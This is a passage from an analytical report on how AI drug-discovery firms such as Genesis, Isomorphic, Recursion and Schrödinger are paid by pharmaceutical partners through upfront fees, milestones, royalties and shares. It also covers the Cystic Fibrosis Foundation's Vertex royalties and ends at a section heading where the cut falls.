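Incyte is also letting Genesis train the next version of GEMS on unpublished results from Incyte's laboratories. If the data improves GEMS, Genesis's work for other customers, such as Gilead, could benefit too, unless the contract with Incyte forbids that use. Incyte and Genesis have said only that Genesis will use the data securely. MSD also gives Isomorphic data, but those two companies have described it only as an input to the work on MSD's target.

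If Incyte's data makes GEMS more valuable, the shares it bought in Genesis should be worth more, even if none of its own five programmes succeeds. Without that stake, Incyte would probably have been more reluctant to share the data, particularly since a better GEMS could help its competitors.

### How much of the money is certain

The table compares upfront payments with headline values. The Genesis figures include only the targets named at signing. The table omits MSD and Johnson & Johnson because their payments are not public.

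| Deal | Upfront payment | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic–Lilly, 2024 | $45 million | $1.745 billion | 2.6% |
| Isomorphic–Novartis, 2024 | $37.5 million | $1.238 billion | 3.0% |
| Insilico–Lilly, 2026 | $115 million | about $2.75 billion | 4.2% |
| Genesis–Incyte, 2025 | $30 million | $620 million | 4.8% |
| Genesis–Incyte, 2026, cash only | $80 million | $1.24 billion | 6.5% |
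| Genesis–Incyte, 2026, with shares | $120 million | $1.28 billion | 9.4% |

Goodwin's median for deals signed before human trials was 3.7%, so these AI firms' terms are fairly ordinary. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte pays Genesis $80M to expand AI-fueled drug discovery pact* called the latest Genesis deal "heavily backloaded". All the deals in the table are heavily backloaded, though, and Genesis gets the largest share upfront.

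The cash per target is more informative than the percentages, because a company can raise a deal's headline value without paying more upfront by promising larger sales milestones. Where the number of targets is known, the cash per target is similar. Novartis paid $12.5 million, and Incyte paid $15 million and then $16 million. Three figures are too few to establish a market price, but they suggest that, before seeing a molecule, a drug company will pay roughly $12 million to $16 million for a specialist AI firm to make a serious attempt at one target.

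Novartis and Incyte each commissioned more work within about 15 months of signing their first deals, without waiting for a drug to succeed in patients, so they were presumably satisfied with the early results. Repeat business is weak evidence that AI-designed drugs will work, but it shows how an AI firm can earn money from useful design work long before it receives any royalty. Recursion and Exscientia have a longer record of payments from such partnerships.

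### Who does the work and controls the drug

The AI firm usually designs the molecule, and the drug company is responsible for it after that. The table shows what the companies have disclosed about these arrangements.

| Question | Isomorphic | Insilico–Lilly | Genesis–Incyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | Apparently the partner | Insilico for existing drugs; Lilly for new programmes | Incyte |
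| Who makes and tests molecules? | Johnson & Johnson runs the tests in its deal; the split with other partners is not fully public | Insilico did so for existing drugs; the split for new ones is not public | Incyte supplies experimental data; the full split is not public |
| Who has rights to the drug? | MSD makes and sells it; the other contracts are less clear | Lilly has an exclusive licence to the existing drugs; rights to new ones are not public | Incyte has exclusive rights to develop and sell |
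| Who pays for trials? | The partner, with an option for Isomorphic to contribute in the MSD deal | Apparently Lilly | Apparently Incyte |

Lilly and MSD almost certainly chose the targets in their deals with Isomorphic, although Isomorphic has not said outright that its partners choose every target. Hassabis described the Lilly partnership as applying Isomorphic's technology to Lilly's own development programmes, and MSD's target was already important to MSD. Choosing the target is a large part of the risk, and if the partner chooses badly, Isomorphic will lose its later milestones and royalty however good its design.

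Laboratory work also limits how much an AI firm can do alone. A model may propose thousands of molecules, but chemists have to make some of them and test them to see which predictions were wrong. Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* describes the company's scientists and their partners deciding together what to design, make and test next. The AI firm takes part throughout the search, rather than selling access to a model and learning years later what the customer found.

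That involvement makes it easier to justify a royalty. Isomorphic will have records of which designs it sent to MSD, and MSD will know which ones it tested. The partners can still argue over a molecule that MSD's chemists altered later, but they start from a list of designs for an agreed target.

None of the companies has published its patent terms, so the announcements don't fully establish who owns the drugs. An AI firm could own a drug's patent even if its partner has the exclusive right to develop and sell the drug. Patent ownership makes little difference to the royalty, but it could matter more if the partner abandoned the drug, because the AI firm might then want the rights back to offer the molecule to someone else. Companies often negotiate the return of rights when they license a drug, but none of the announcements mentions it.

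### Which way the cash and shares go

An upfront payment leaves the AI firm with a much smaller loss when a search fails. Suppose an AI firm spends $20 million designing a drug for one target, matching the value of the AI used in the earlier example. If it receives $12.5 million upfront, the average per target that Novartis paid Isomorphic, a failure costs it $7.5 million, or less if the partner also pays some research costs. Under Altman's subsidy, a failure would cost OpenAI the whole $20 million.

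The gap grows with each attempt. If one candidate in 22 reaches the market, an AI firm that receives upfront payments would need $165 million in milestones and royalties to break even on all 22. OpenAI, without upfront payments, would need $440 million. It could ask for a higher royalty, but a drug company that expects $1 billion in annual sales from the drug might prefer to pay the $12.5 million upfront.

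Paying upfront also encourages the drug company to choose its targets carefully. MSD is unlikely to spend money and laboratory time on a target that its own biologists doubt. If the AI were free until a drug reached the market, a company might keep its best targets for itself and send OpenAI the ones it had nearly given up on. The company would still have to pay to make and test the molecules, which would discourage this somewhat. OpenAI could insist on approving each target, but it would need experienced drug hunters to judge them.

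Shares, too, have mostly gone from AI firms to drug companies. In addition to Incyte's purchase, Lilly agreed in advance to buy shares in Insilico's December 2025 Hong Kong listing, as a cornerstone investor. According to Dogum, Bristol Myers Squibb led a $237 million investment in October 2026 in Pathos AI, which uses AI agents to guide cancer drug development. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026) reported that Sanofi and Pfizer backed a $787 million share sale by Earendil Labs, which has an AI platform for finding drugs. Altman's idea of OpenAI as an investor would reverse this pattern, although the software firm Schrödinger has held shares in drug companies.

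Large drug companies usually pay AI firms because they have plenty of money, while firms such as Genesis and Insilico need cash for staff and computing. OpenAI is much bigger than a typical AI drug firm, so it could afford to be the investor. But the largest drug companies would have little need for its money. MSD's cancer drug Keytruda alone brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, as Robinson noted, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. MSD could pay an ordinary AI bill from a few hours of Keytruda sales and avoid giving up a royalty. OpenAI's offer would be more attractive to a small biotechnology company, which might otherwise have to sell shares to pay for the computing.

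## How much Recursion and Exscientia were actually paid

Most of Isomorphic's, Insilico's and Genesis's deals are too recent to show how much of a deal's headline value an AI firm eventually collects. Recursion and Exscientia have a longer record. Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, runs automated experiments on living cells and uses AI to look for patterns in the results. Exscientia, a British company, used AI to design molecules. Each signed a multi-billion-dollar deal in the winter of 2021–22. Recursion bought Exscientia in November 2024 and now reports the payments from both deals. By October 2026 the two firms' partners had paid no royalties, but had made at least $510 million in other payments, about 2.5% of the most they could owe.

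### What the partners promised

Roche and its American subsidiary Genentech signed with Recursion in December 2021 and paid $150 million upfront for work on brain diseases and one type of cancer. The three companies may start up to 40 small-molecule programmes over a decade or longer, according to Recursion's 2025 annual report and its introduction, *A Letter from Our CEO*. Each programme could earn Recursion more than $300 million in milestone payments, which across all 40 gives the deal its headline value of about $12 billion. The royalty is tiered and rises to a high single-digit percentage.

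Sanofi signed with Exscientia in January 2022. It paid $100 million upfront for work on up to 15 targets in cancer and immune disease, and agreed to pay up to $5.2 billion in milestones. Recursion (2026) put the maximum at $343 million per programme, with tiered royalties that reach double digits.

Recursion's smaller deal with Bayer began in 2020 with work on fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in organs, and Bayer paid $30 million upfront. In November 2023 the companies announced a revised agreement covering up to seven cancer targets, under which Recursion could receive up to $1.5 billion plus royalties. Recursion also took over Exscientia's 2023 agreement with Merck KGaA, a German company separate from MSD.

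Roche paid 1.2% of its deal's headline value upfront and Sanofi paid 1.9%, well below Goodwin's median of 3.7%. That is $3.75 million per allowed programme for Roche and $6.7 million for Sanofi, compared with the $12 million to $16 million per target that Isomorphic and Genesis received. The comparison is a little unfair, because Novartis and Incyte were paying for targets they had committed to, while Roche was paying partly for the right to start programmes it might never want.

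### What they have paid

The table lists the payments from Roche and Sanofi up to October 2026. Recursion announced most of them individually. The amounts marked with an asterisk are the differences between its running totals and the payments it announced.

| Date | Partner | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Roche and Genentech | Upfront payment | $150 million |
| January 2022 | Sanofi | Upfront payment, to Exscientia | $100 million |
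| 2022 to 2025 | Sanofi | First four milestones | $30 million* |
| August 2024 | Roche and Genentech | Map of nerve cells | $30 million |
| October 2025 | Roche and Genentech | Map of the brain's immune cells | $30 million |
| By February 2026 | Roche and Genentech | Other payments | $3 million* |
| February 2026 | Sanofi | Fifth milestone, for a cancer programme | $4 million |
| By August 2026 | Roche and Genentech | Probably the first brain-disease target | $3 million* |
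| October 2026 | Sanofi | Option on molecules | $10 million |
| To October 2026 | Both | Royalties | $0 |

These payments total $360 million, of which Roche paid $216 million and Sanofi paid $144 million. Upfront payments were 69% of the total, the two map fees were 17% and everything else was 14%. Recursion's total from all partners had passed $500 million by November 2025, so other partners, including Bayer and Merck KGaA, have paid more than $140 million.

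Partners paid the $510 million to the two firms combined, but Recursion's own shareholders had the use of only some of it. Exscientia received Sanofi's $100 million almost three years before the merger and had spent part of its cash by then.

Recursion's reported revenue is a poor guide to new payments because the company counts an upfront payment as revenue gradually, as it does the work. In the first half of 2026 it reported $13.6 million of operating revenue but received only $4.0 million in cash from partners. At the end of June it still had about $140 million of unearned revenue, which is money received for work not yet done. *Recursion Pharmaceuticals (NASDAQ:RXRX) Given New $7.00 Price Target at JPMorgan Chase* (Wilder, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $18.55 million. Much of that could be money that Roche and Sanofi paid years earlier, so adding it to the table would risk counting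 the same dollars twice.

### The share of the headline value

Roche has paid 1.8% of its deal's headline value and Sanofi 2.7%. Recursion reported receiving over $500 million from all its partners combined and said it could receive over $20 billion more in milestones. Including payments made since then, the share paid is about 2.5%.

In November 2025, a few months before the annual report gave the $20 billion figure, Recursion described its possible future milestones as exceeding $10 billion, according to 1stOncology's *Recursion Reports Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results and Provides Business Update*. On that figure, partners would have paid nearly 5%. Both descriptions can be true, but $20 billion fits the contracts better because Roche, Sanofi and Bayer could owe almost $19 billion between them. The 2.5% may be slightly too high, because the receipts probably include money from older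 deals that can no longer produce payments.

The share paid is far smaller without the money that did not depend on progress towards a drug. Excluding Roche's upfront payment and the two map fees leaves at most $6 million for the programmes, or 0.05% of the $12 billion. Sanofi's milestones come to $44 million, or 0.8% of the $5.2 billion.

### Getting paid before there is a drug

Roche's map fees are the least familiar of these payments. To make a map, Recursion disables the genes in a type of human cell one at a time and records how the cells change. Machine learning then finds genes whose loss has similar effects, which suggests that they work together and that a drug acting on one might influence the others. For the nerve-cell map, Recursion grew more than a trillion cells from stem cells and used some of them. Roche paid $30 million when it exercised its option on the finished map.

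Roche owed that fee for a useful set of data, even if the data never led to a medicine. Recursion called the payments milestones, but they were closer to the price of a product, and they arrived within four years of signing. Recursion could not have sold many maps at that price. Roche had accepted six by February 2026, according to 1stOncology's *Recursion Reports Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Financial Results*, and the other four brought in no more than $3 million in total.

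Even $30 million may not have been very profitable. Recursion assigned 50 people to the nerve-cell map, and Roche took up its option 32 months after signing. If all 50 had worked on it throughout, the fee would have come to about $225,000 per person per year, before subtracting the cost of growing cells and running computers. Part of Roche's $150 million upfront payment presumably covered the remaining costs.

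Sanofi's payments follow the ordinary steps of molecule design. Sanofi paid the fifth milestone, $4 million, for a lead series, which is a family of related molecules good enough to refine into a drug. Recursion (2026) described the target as a very challenging one in cancer. Insider Monkey's *Recursion (RXRX) Enters New Growth Phase as Sanofi Kicks Off Drug Collab* reported that Sanofi paid another $10 million in October after taking up an option on molecules Recursion had designed. Both payments were small and, like other research milestones, rewarded laboratory results. The $4 million is 1.2% of what Sanofi could owe on one programme.

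The payments have not covered the cost of the work, at least recently. Recursion's "cost of revenue", which is mainly its spending on research for partners, was $24.0 million in the first half of 2026, against operating revenue of $13.6 million. In the first half of 2025, it was $42.0 million against $33.9 million. The revenue figures already include a portion of the old upfront payments, and only later milestones or royalties could make up the difference.

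Recursion also has its own drugs in trials, which cost much more. Its cash operating costs were $191 million in the first half of 2026, and partners' payments covered about 2% of them. All the money partners have ever paid Recursion and Exscientia would cover about 16 months of Recursion's spending at its 2026 rate. Investors provide most of its other funding, as they do for Isomorphic. The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026) says the company raised $200 million in October 2026. That is 20 times what Sanofi paid it that month.

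Early milestones may make that kind of fundraising easier. Recursion's shares rose by as much as 17.9% on the day it announced Sanofi's $10 million payment. Based on the company's value of $1.8 billion a month later, that rise was worth roughly $320 million, so investors were reacting to more than the cash. They may have taken Sanofi's decision as evidence that the molecules were good. But Recursion reported trial results at about the same time, which could explain some of the rise, and by mid-November the shares were back near their lowest price of the year.

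On Altman's terms, the two firms would have collected nothing from any of these partners so far.

### Which programmes moved forward

Genentech took forward the first brain-disease target from its deal with Recursion in August 2026, four years and eight months after signing. The two companies had picked the target from the maps, then tested in turn whether it affected the expected biological pathway, changed how the cells worked, and altered signs of the disease. Recursion will now begin designing molecules against it. One other small-molecule programme had started by February 2026, which makes two out of a possible 40.

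Sanofi and Recursion have at least five joint programmes out of a possible 15. In August, Recursion expected some of them to reach the drug-candidate stage within 6 to 12 months. In February it had made a similar prediction of 12 to 18 months, so the schedule seems to have held.

Exscientia's older partnerships got further, with mixed results. Bristol Myers Squibb paid it $20 million in 2021 for an immune-system drug and began a Phase I trial in 2023. Sumitomo Pharma took DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, into a clinical trial in 2020, and many reports called it the first AI-designed drug to reach one. Sumitomo dropped it in 2022 because the Phase I results did not meet its criteria. Recursion and Bayer also stopped their work on fibrosis, but Bayer kept the partnership and chose new targets in cancer.

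Failures at the laboratory stage are harder to see from outside, because a company that readily announces a $4 million milestone has little reason to announce that a partner has lost interest in a target. Some of the ten or so places left in the Sanofi deal may belong to programmes that started and stopped.

### Are the deals just too young?

Arguably, 2.5% is about what one should expect after five years, because most of the money falls due when a drug wins approval or sells well, and neither could have happened yet. Even if Recursion quickly finds a molecule for Genentech's brain-disease target, the drug would reach the market in about 2037, given the usual times for animal tests, trials and review. With a slower search and longer trials, it would arrive in about 2043. It is therefore too early to judge the royalties, or most of the milestones, by what the partners have paid.

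But age explains only part of the gap. Suppose a deal has Goodwin's typical split of 3.7% upfront, 33% in development milestones and 64% in sales milestones. Suppose also, very generously, that every programme produces a candidate good enough for animal tests. At the success rates given earlier, 4.5% of those candidates would win approval.

If the contract spread the development money evenly over the choice of the candidate, the start of each trial phase and approval, about 43% of it would fall due, or 14% of the headline value. Sales milestones would add 3% if every approved drug sold well enough to trigger all of them. With the upfront payment, the partner would eventually pay about 21% of the headline value. If all the development money depended on approval instead, the total would be about 8%. Real contracts probably pay between the two, less an allowance for searches that never produce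 a candidate. The share of the headline value paid to Recursion should therefore rise a good deal as its programmes age, but on these odds its partners would never pay roughly four-fifths of it.

The calculation also assumes that the partners start every programme the contract allows. Roche has started two in the almost five years since the deal began. Recursion spent much of that time building the maps, which it can reuse, so new programmes may come faster from now on. If Roche eventually starts ten, the most it could owe in milestones falls from $12 billion to about $3 billion, even if no drug fails.

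Recursion's short-term forecast is a better test because it doesn't depend on trials that take a decade. In November 2025 the company expected more than $100 million in milestone payments by the end of 2026 (Recursion, 2025). The payments in the table since then total $17 million, or $47 million if the forecast included the October 2025 map fee. Unless a large payment arrives in December, Recursion will have collected less than half of what it expected from the early milestones, which an AI firm should be best placed to predict.

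The merger gives another idea of what such promises are worth. Recursion paid about $630 million for Exscientia, almost all of it in shares, and got $277 million in cash along with the business. In its accounts, Recursion valued Exscientia's AI platform at $182 million, based on expected income from the platform, the chance of success and a discount rate of 10.5% a year. That is about 3.5% of the milestones that Sanofi alone had promised, even though Exscientia used the platform for its own drugs as well as its partners'.

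## Schrödinger's software fees, shareholdings and royalties

Recursion and Exscientia did research for their partners, whereas Schrödinger, a New York company founded in 1990, earns most of its revenue by selling chemistry software. It has no claim on the drugs that customers find with the software. Its own scientists also work on some drug projects in return for milestone payments, royalties or shares. The software is the same in both cases, which suggests that a supplier has to contribute research as well as software to get a share of a drug.

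The software predicts how molecules will behave. Its best-known method, free-energy perturbation, simulates the forces between atoms to estimate how a small change to a molecule will affect how tightly it binds to a target. Chemists can then compare many possible changes and make only the most promising molecules.

### Two businesses

Schrödinger reported that software brought in 78% of its 2025 revenue and drug discovery 22%. The table adds half-year figures from Schrödinger (2026), which list grants, such as those from the Gates Foundation, separately.

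| Revenue | Full year 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $199.5 million | $81.0 million | $68.1 million |
| Drug discovery | $56.4 million | $24.2 million | $45.9 million |
| Grants | Included above | $9.1 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | $255.9 million | $114.3 million | $117.5 million |

Schrödinger's total revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $64.5 million, up 18.7% from a year earlier, as Rich reported in *60,036 Shares of Schrodinger, Inc. $SDGR Bought by Calamos Advisors LLC* (2026).

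The fall in software revenue is mostly an accounting effect. When a customer installs the software on its own computers, Schrödinger counts much of the fee as revenue straight away. It is moving customers to a hosted version, whose fees it counts gradually over the contract. The annual value of the contracts it billed in the second quarter of 2026 rose by 27%.

Large drug companies pay modest sums for the software. Schrödinger (2026) reported that its contracts with the top 20 drug companies had an annual value of $80.8 million in 2025. All 20 are customers, according to Hunterbrook Media's *Schrödinger*, so the average is about $4 million each. For that price, a company can use the software in its own research without giving Schrödinger a share of what its drugs earn.

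Software is also the more profitable business. In the first half of 2026, Schrödinger spent about 30 cents to deliver each dollar of software revenue and 70 cents to deliver each dollar of drug-discovery revenue. Without one $10 million milestone payment, the drug-discovery figure would have been 90 cents. In the first half of 2025, the drug-discovery work cost more than it brought in.

Those figures leave out Schrödinger's gains from shares in other companies, which it reports separately from revenue. Even with these gains, it lost $103.3 million in 2025.

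### Nimbus and zasocitinib

Schrödinger's largest known payment from a single drug came from its shares in Nimbus Therapeutics, which it founded with the investment firm Atlas Venture in 2009. It received the shares in return for supplying software, computing and scientists to run simulations. Nimbus managed the drug programmes and hired outside laboratories to make and test the molecules.

One of the programmes targeted TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals in immune cells. TYK2 closely resembles several other proteins that the body needs for making blood cells and fighting infection. A good drug has to block TYK2 without blocking the others, and simulations of binding can help chemists find a molecule that does this.

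Takeda, a Japanese drug company, agreed in December 2022 to buy the Nimbus subsidiary that owned the drug, now called zasocitinib. It paid $4 billion upfront when the deal closed in February 2023. The drug had finished a Phase II trial in psoriasis but had not started Phase III.

Hunterbrook Media put Schrödinger's cash from the sale at $111 million, or 2.8% of the upfront price. The total may be somewhat higher if that figure leaves out later distributions. Schrödinger's stake in Nimbus was probably larger than 2.8%, since Nimbus had to cover taxes and other costs before paying its shareholders. Still, Schrödinger received only a small fraction of the price, although it was a founder of Nimbus and had supplied the main technology. The investors who had paid for the laboratory work and the trials owned most of the company.

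Schrödinger could still receive more. Takeda will owe Nimbus another $1 billion if annual sales of zasocitinib reach $4 billion, and a further $1 billion if they reach $5 billion, though few drugs ever sell that well. If Schrödinger received 2.8% of each payment, it would get $28 million each time. It appears to have no separate royalty on zasocitinib, so its only remaining interest in the drug would be its Nimbus shares.

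In June 2026, zasocitinib beat Sotyktu, Bristol Myers Squibb's TYK2 drug, in a head-to-head trial, as Gardner reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on Sotyktu. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026) attributed the gap to how selectively the drugs block TYK2 and how long they suppress a related inflammatory signal. She led the trial, so she is not a neutral judge. Selectivity is the kind of property that Schrödinger's software helps chemists improve.

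In early December 2026, zasocitinib was still awaiting FDA approval. The agency had accepted Takeda's application for priority review in September, after Phase III trials in nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that a decision is due in mid-March 2027. Schrödinger will therefore have received its $111 million about four years before Takeda sells the first pill.

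### Other shareholdings and royalties

Schrödinger also helped start Morphic, which was developing a pill for inflammatory bowel disease. In July 2024, Schrödinger (2024) reported owning 834,968 Morphic shares and being entitled to low single-digit royalties on the drugs Morphic had in trials. Lilly bought Morphic that summer for about $3.2 billion, and Schrödinger received $47.6 million for its shares, or $57 a share. A change of owner does not normally cancel a royalty, so Lilly would presumably owe Schrödinger a percentage of sales if one of those drugs reached the market.

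Lilly bought another of these companies, Ajax Therapeutics, in the second quarter of 2026. Ajax was developing a blood-cancer drug that the FDA had cleared for human trials two years earlier. Schrödinger (2026) gave the price as $2.3 billion and its stake as about 6%. Its accounts show $46.6 million in cash from all its shareholdings that quarter, much less than the $138 million those figures would suggest for Ajax alone. Schrödinger also counted a $10 million milestone linked to the purchase as drug-discovery revenue.

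So far, Schrödinger has collected at most about 40% of what its stake in Ajax and the announced $2.3 billion price would suggest. The most likely explanation is that Lilly will pay much of that price only if the drug succeeds. Ajax's later investors may also have had first claim on the money. Schrödinger could receive more in future.

According to MarketBeat, in February 2026 Schrödinger also held shares in Nimbus and in Structure Therapeutics, which is developing an obesity pill. Structure is publicly traded, so Schrödinger can sell those shares without waiting for someone to buy the company. Schrödinger raised $20.3 million from shareholdings in the first quarter of 2026, before the Ajax sale closed.

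Schrödinger could earn royalties on 16 active programmes at the end of 2025, up from 13 a year earlier. MarketBeat reported that most of the rates were in the high single digits, around the top of Goodwin's range for early-stage contracts. If all 16 programmes were just entering animal tests, the expected number of approved drugs would be 0.7 at the success rates given earlier. Some are further along and others have not reached that stage, so one or two approvals is a reasonable hope.

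### Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb

Schrödinger's 2024 deal with Novartis covered both drug discovery and software. Novartis paid $150 million upfront for joint work on several targets, with up to about $2.3 billion in milestones and a tiered royalty from the mid-single digits to the low double digits. Novartis separately extended its software licence for three years. The upfront payment was about 6% of the headline value, well above Goodwin's 3.7% median.

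That payment probably explains much of the increase in drug-discovery revenue from $27.2 million in 2024 to $56.4 million in 2025, because Schrödinger, like Recursion, records upfront payments as revenue as it does the work.

Bristol Myers Squibb has signed each kind of contract. In 2020 it paid Schrödinger $55 million upfront for research on up to five targets, and promised milestone payments and royalties. In August 2026 it agreed to use Bunsen, Schrödinger's new AI agent, across much more of its research organisation. Bunsen plans and runs Schrödinger's simulations and interprets the results, so scientists with no training in computational chemistry can use the simulations.

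Schrödinger called the 2026 contract a "strategic software agreement" and gave no price. It announced no milestones or royalties, though it readily announces them for other deals. Scientists from Schrödinger and Bristol Myers Squibb will work together on new features for the Bunsen software, but this does not commit Schrödinger to designing a particular drug.

In the same results, Schrödinger announced a project with Simcere, a Chinese drug company. Schrödinger will lead the design of a drug, and Simcere will take it through animal tests and clinical trials. This time Schrödinger will receive milestone payments and a tiered royalty.

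By September 2026, Schrödinger's licensing deals and co-founded companies had brought in more than $750 million, according to Schrödinger (2026). Novartis's upfront payment and the cash from Nimbus, Morphic and Ajax would account for about half of that. The total is large for a company of Schrödinger's size, but the oldest of these ventures dates from 2009, and software would bring in as much in under four years at the 2025 rate.

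### Leaving the trials to others

Until recently, Schrödinger also paid for trials of its own drugs. In mid-2025 it had three cancer drugs in Phase I. That August it was finishing Phase I work on one, SGR-1505, and considering options for developing it further, according to Schrödinger's *Second Quarter Total Revenue of $54.8 Million, Software Revenue of $40.5 Million* (2025). Later that month it dropped another, SGR-2921, after linking it to two patients' deaths.

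In November 2025 Schrödinger decided to stop running clinical trials on its own once the remaining Phase I studies were complete. The company expected this and earlier cuts to save about $70 million (Schrödinger, 2025). It still discovers drugs, but it now wants partners or outside investors to pay for testing them in people. Its research and development spending fell by only 5% in the first half of 2026, to $84.8 million, but that figure also covers work on the software.

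The new approach led Schrödinger to found Tectora with two investment firms in September 2026. Schrödinger gave the company two early programmes for immune diseases in return for shares and rights to milestone payments and royalties. The investors put in $55 million. At Sertkaya and colleagues' average costs, that would take one drug through animal tests and the first two trial phases, with some left over.

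Schrödinger knows far more about drug design than OpenAI does, and it has chosen to limit its losses on trials. Altman proposed paying for AI use and said nothing about trials, so Schrödinger's choice isn't a direct argument against his subsidy. But it suggests OpenAI would need other investors in any small company it backed, and those investors would want much of the return.

### What earned the share

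The table sets out what Schrödinger contributes in each kind of deal.

| Deal | What Schrödinger contributes | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Software and support | A fee |
| Bristol Myers Squibb, 2026 | Software, an AI agent and joint work on new features | Price not public; no royalty announced |
| Novartis, 2024 | Design work on several targets | Upfront payment, milestones and royalties |
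| Simcere, 2026 | Leadership of the drug's design | Milestones and royalties |
| Nimbus | A role in founding the company, software, computing and scientists | Shares |
| Tectora | Two existing programmes, software and scientists | Shares, milestones and royalties |

Software access alone does not seem to have earned Schrödinger a share of any of these drugs. Its scientists helped design specific molecules in every case where it has a share. Taking early risk seems to matter less than this design work. Schrödinger took considerable risk at Nimbus, where its equity might have become worthless, but much less with Novartis, which paid $150 million upfront and still agreed to a royalty.

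Hunterbrook Media, by contrast, reported that many start-ups give Schrödinger royalties and shares in order to use its platform. This is probably partly true. A new company with little cash may prefer to give shares instead of cash for software, and Nimbus might never have existed without Schrödinger's technology. But start-ups can also license the software for a fee, so those that give up part of a drug are presumably getting more than a licence. An investment fund linked to Hunterbrook owned Schrödinger shares when the article appeared, which gave Hunterbrook a reason to stress the platform's value.

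Schrödinger supplies its software and its scientists together, so it's impossible to tell from the deals exactly how much each is worth. Partners may want its chemists mainly because they know the software well. If Bunsen lets a customer's own staff get equally good results, Schrödinger may find it harder to justify a royalty for design work, even as it sells more software.

Altman's proposal combines features of Schrödinger's two businesses. A drug company's own scientists would use OpenAI's models, as they do under an ordinary software licence, but OpenAI would bear the cost if the search failed. None of the Schrödinger deals described here is based only on computing and financial risk. OpenAI could strengthen its case for a royalty by assigning scientists to the project, and it would then resemble Isomorphic more than a software supplier.

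### Shares compared with royalties

Schrödinger received cash for its shares in Nimbus, Morphic and Ajax while all their drugs were still in development, and it would keep that money even if they all failed. A royalty on zasocitinib would have paid nothing by the end of 2026.

If Schrödinger had invested the $111 million from its Nimbus shares in early 2023 at 10.5% a year, the discount rate Recursion used for Exscientia's platform, it would have about $223 million by early 2030. If it had instead held a 2% royalty on zasocitinib, similar to its low single-digit rate at Morphic, the drug would need about $11 billion in total sales by then to match that amount, and it cannot launch before 2027. At average success rates, the drug also had roughly an even chance in early 2023 of never being approved.

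A royalty could still earn more over time. If zasocitinib's sales reached $4 billion a year, a 2% royalty would earn Schrödinger $80 million a year, and the total would pass the $111 million in the second year at that level. As a Nimbus shareholder, Schrödinger would receive perhaps $28 million once for the same level of sales. When Nimbus sold the drug early, its shareholders gave up most of the gain from a great success in return for cash they would keep even if the drug failed.

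A supplier's percentage stake also shrinks when the company issues new shares to raise money. If a supplier owns 10% of a company and new investors take a quarter of the company in each of three funding rounds, the supplier ends up with 4.2%. The smaller stake may be worth more, since the money pays for trials that raise the company's value. A royalty normally stays at the agreed rate however many shares the company issues.

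Share values can also change sharply from one quarter to the next. Schrödinger recorded a loss of $13.5 million on its holdings in the first quarter of 2026 and a gain of $45.9 million in the second, mostly from Ajax. A business that depended on such gains to pay its computing bills would need large cash reserves.

A supplier can hold both shares in a start-up and a royalty on its drug, as Schrödinger did at Morphic and does at Tectora. The shares may pay when someone buys the company, and the royalty may pay if the drug sells. A start-up might accept this because neither requires cash upfront. Its other investors may resist, since a royalty lowers the price a buyer will offer for the company.

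Taking shares makes much less sense with a company as large as Novartis, whose value depends on many medicines. A supplier that wants to gain from one new Novartis drug needs milestone payments or a royalty.

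## The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalties on Vertex drugs

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, earned drug royalties mainly by funding research, whereas Schrödinger earned its shares and royalties by helping to design drugs. The foundation's deal is the best-documented case of early research money exchanged for drug royalties, which makes it a useful comparison for Altman's remark that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor. The foundation committed about $150 million to one company's research over 14 years, then sold its royalties for $3.3 billion. No other disease charity is known to have done nearly as well.

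### Paying for the search

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus. Scientists backed by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation found the gene responsible in 1989, but by 1998 no drug treated the underlying cause, and median predicted survival was 32 years. Only about 30,000 Americans had the disease, so drug companies saw little profit in it. When the foundation's chief executive, Robert Beall, telephoned companies to offer them money, only two called back, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

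In 2000 the foundation signed an agreement with Aurora Biosciences, a San Diego company whose robots could test thousands of compounds a day on cells. Nobody knew whether any compound could correct the defect. The foundation agreed to pay $30 million over five years in technology access fees, and up to $46.9 million in total if the work reached clinical milestones, as Welch reported in BioWorld. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora the following year and continued the search.

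The table shows the foundation's main commitments and receipts. The 2004 and 2006 figures come from BioWorld, and the 2011 figure comes from Fielding's *Nonprofit Disease Foundation Investments in Biotechnology Companies* (2011).

| Year | Committed to Aurora or Vertex | Received from selling royalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $30 million, plus clinical milestones | |
| 2004 | $21 million | |
| 2006 | $22 million | |
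| 2011 | Up to $75 million | |
| 2014 | | $3.3 billion |
| 2016 | $75 million, plus up to $6 million a year | |
| 2020 | | $575 million, plus a possible $75 million |

Excluding Aurora's clinical milestones, the commitments up to 2011 total $148 million, which is consistent with the $150 million reported in BioCentury's *CF Foundation sells royalty rights for $3.3B* (2014).

The money first paid for screening. By 2006 it was supporting chemistry on "correctors", compounds that help a faulty protein reach the cell surface, and part of the 2011 money went to a corrector about to enter Phase II. Beall told Fielding that Vertex might have developed the drug in three or four years anyway, but that his $75 million would bring it forward by two or three years. A purely commercial investor might have left Vertex to fund the work itself.

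The foundation also provided help that Vertex could not easily have bought. Preston Campbell, who later ran the foundation, described some of this help in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress* (2018): a network of care centres, a patient registry that helped researchers plan trials, and laboratory tests that used lung cells from transplant patients. The foundation's trial network ran almost all American trials of cystic fibrosis drugs, whoever owned the drug.

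### What Vertex owed

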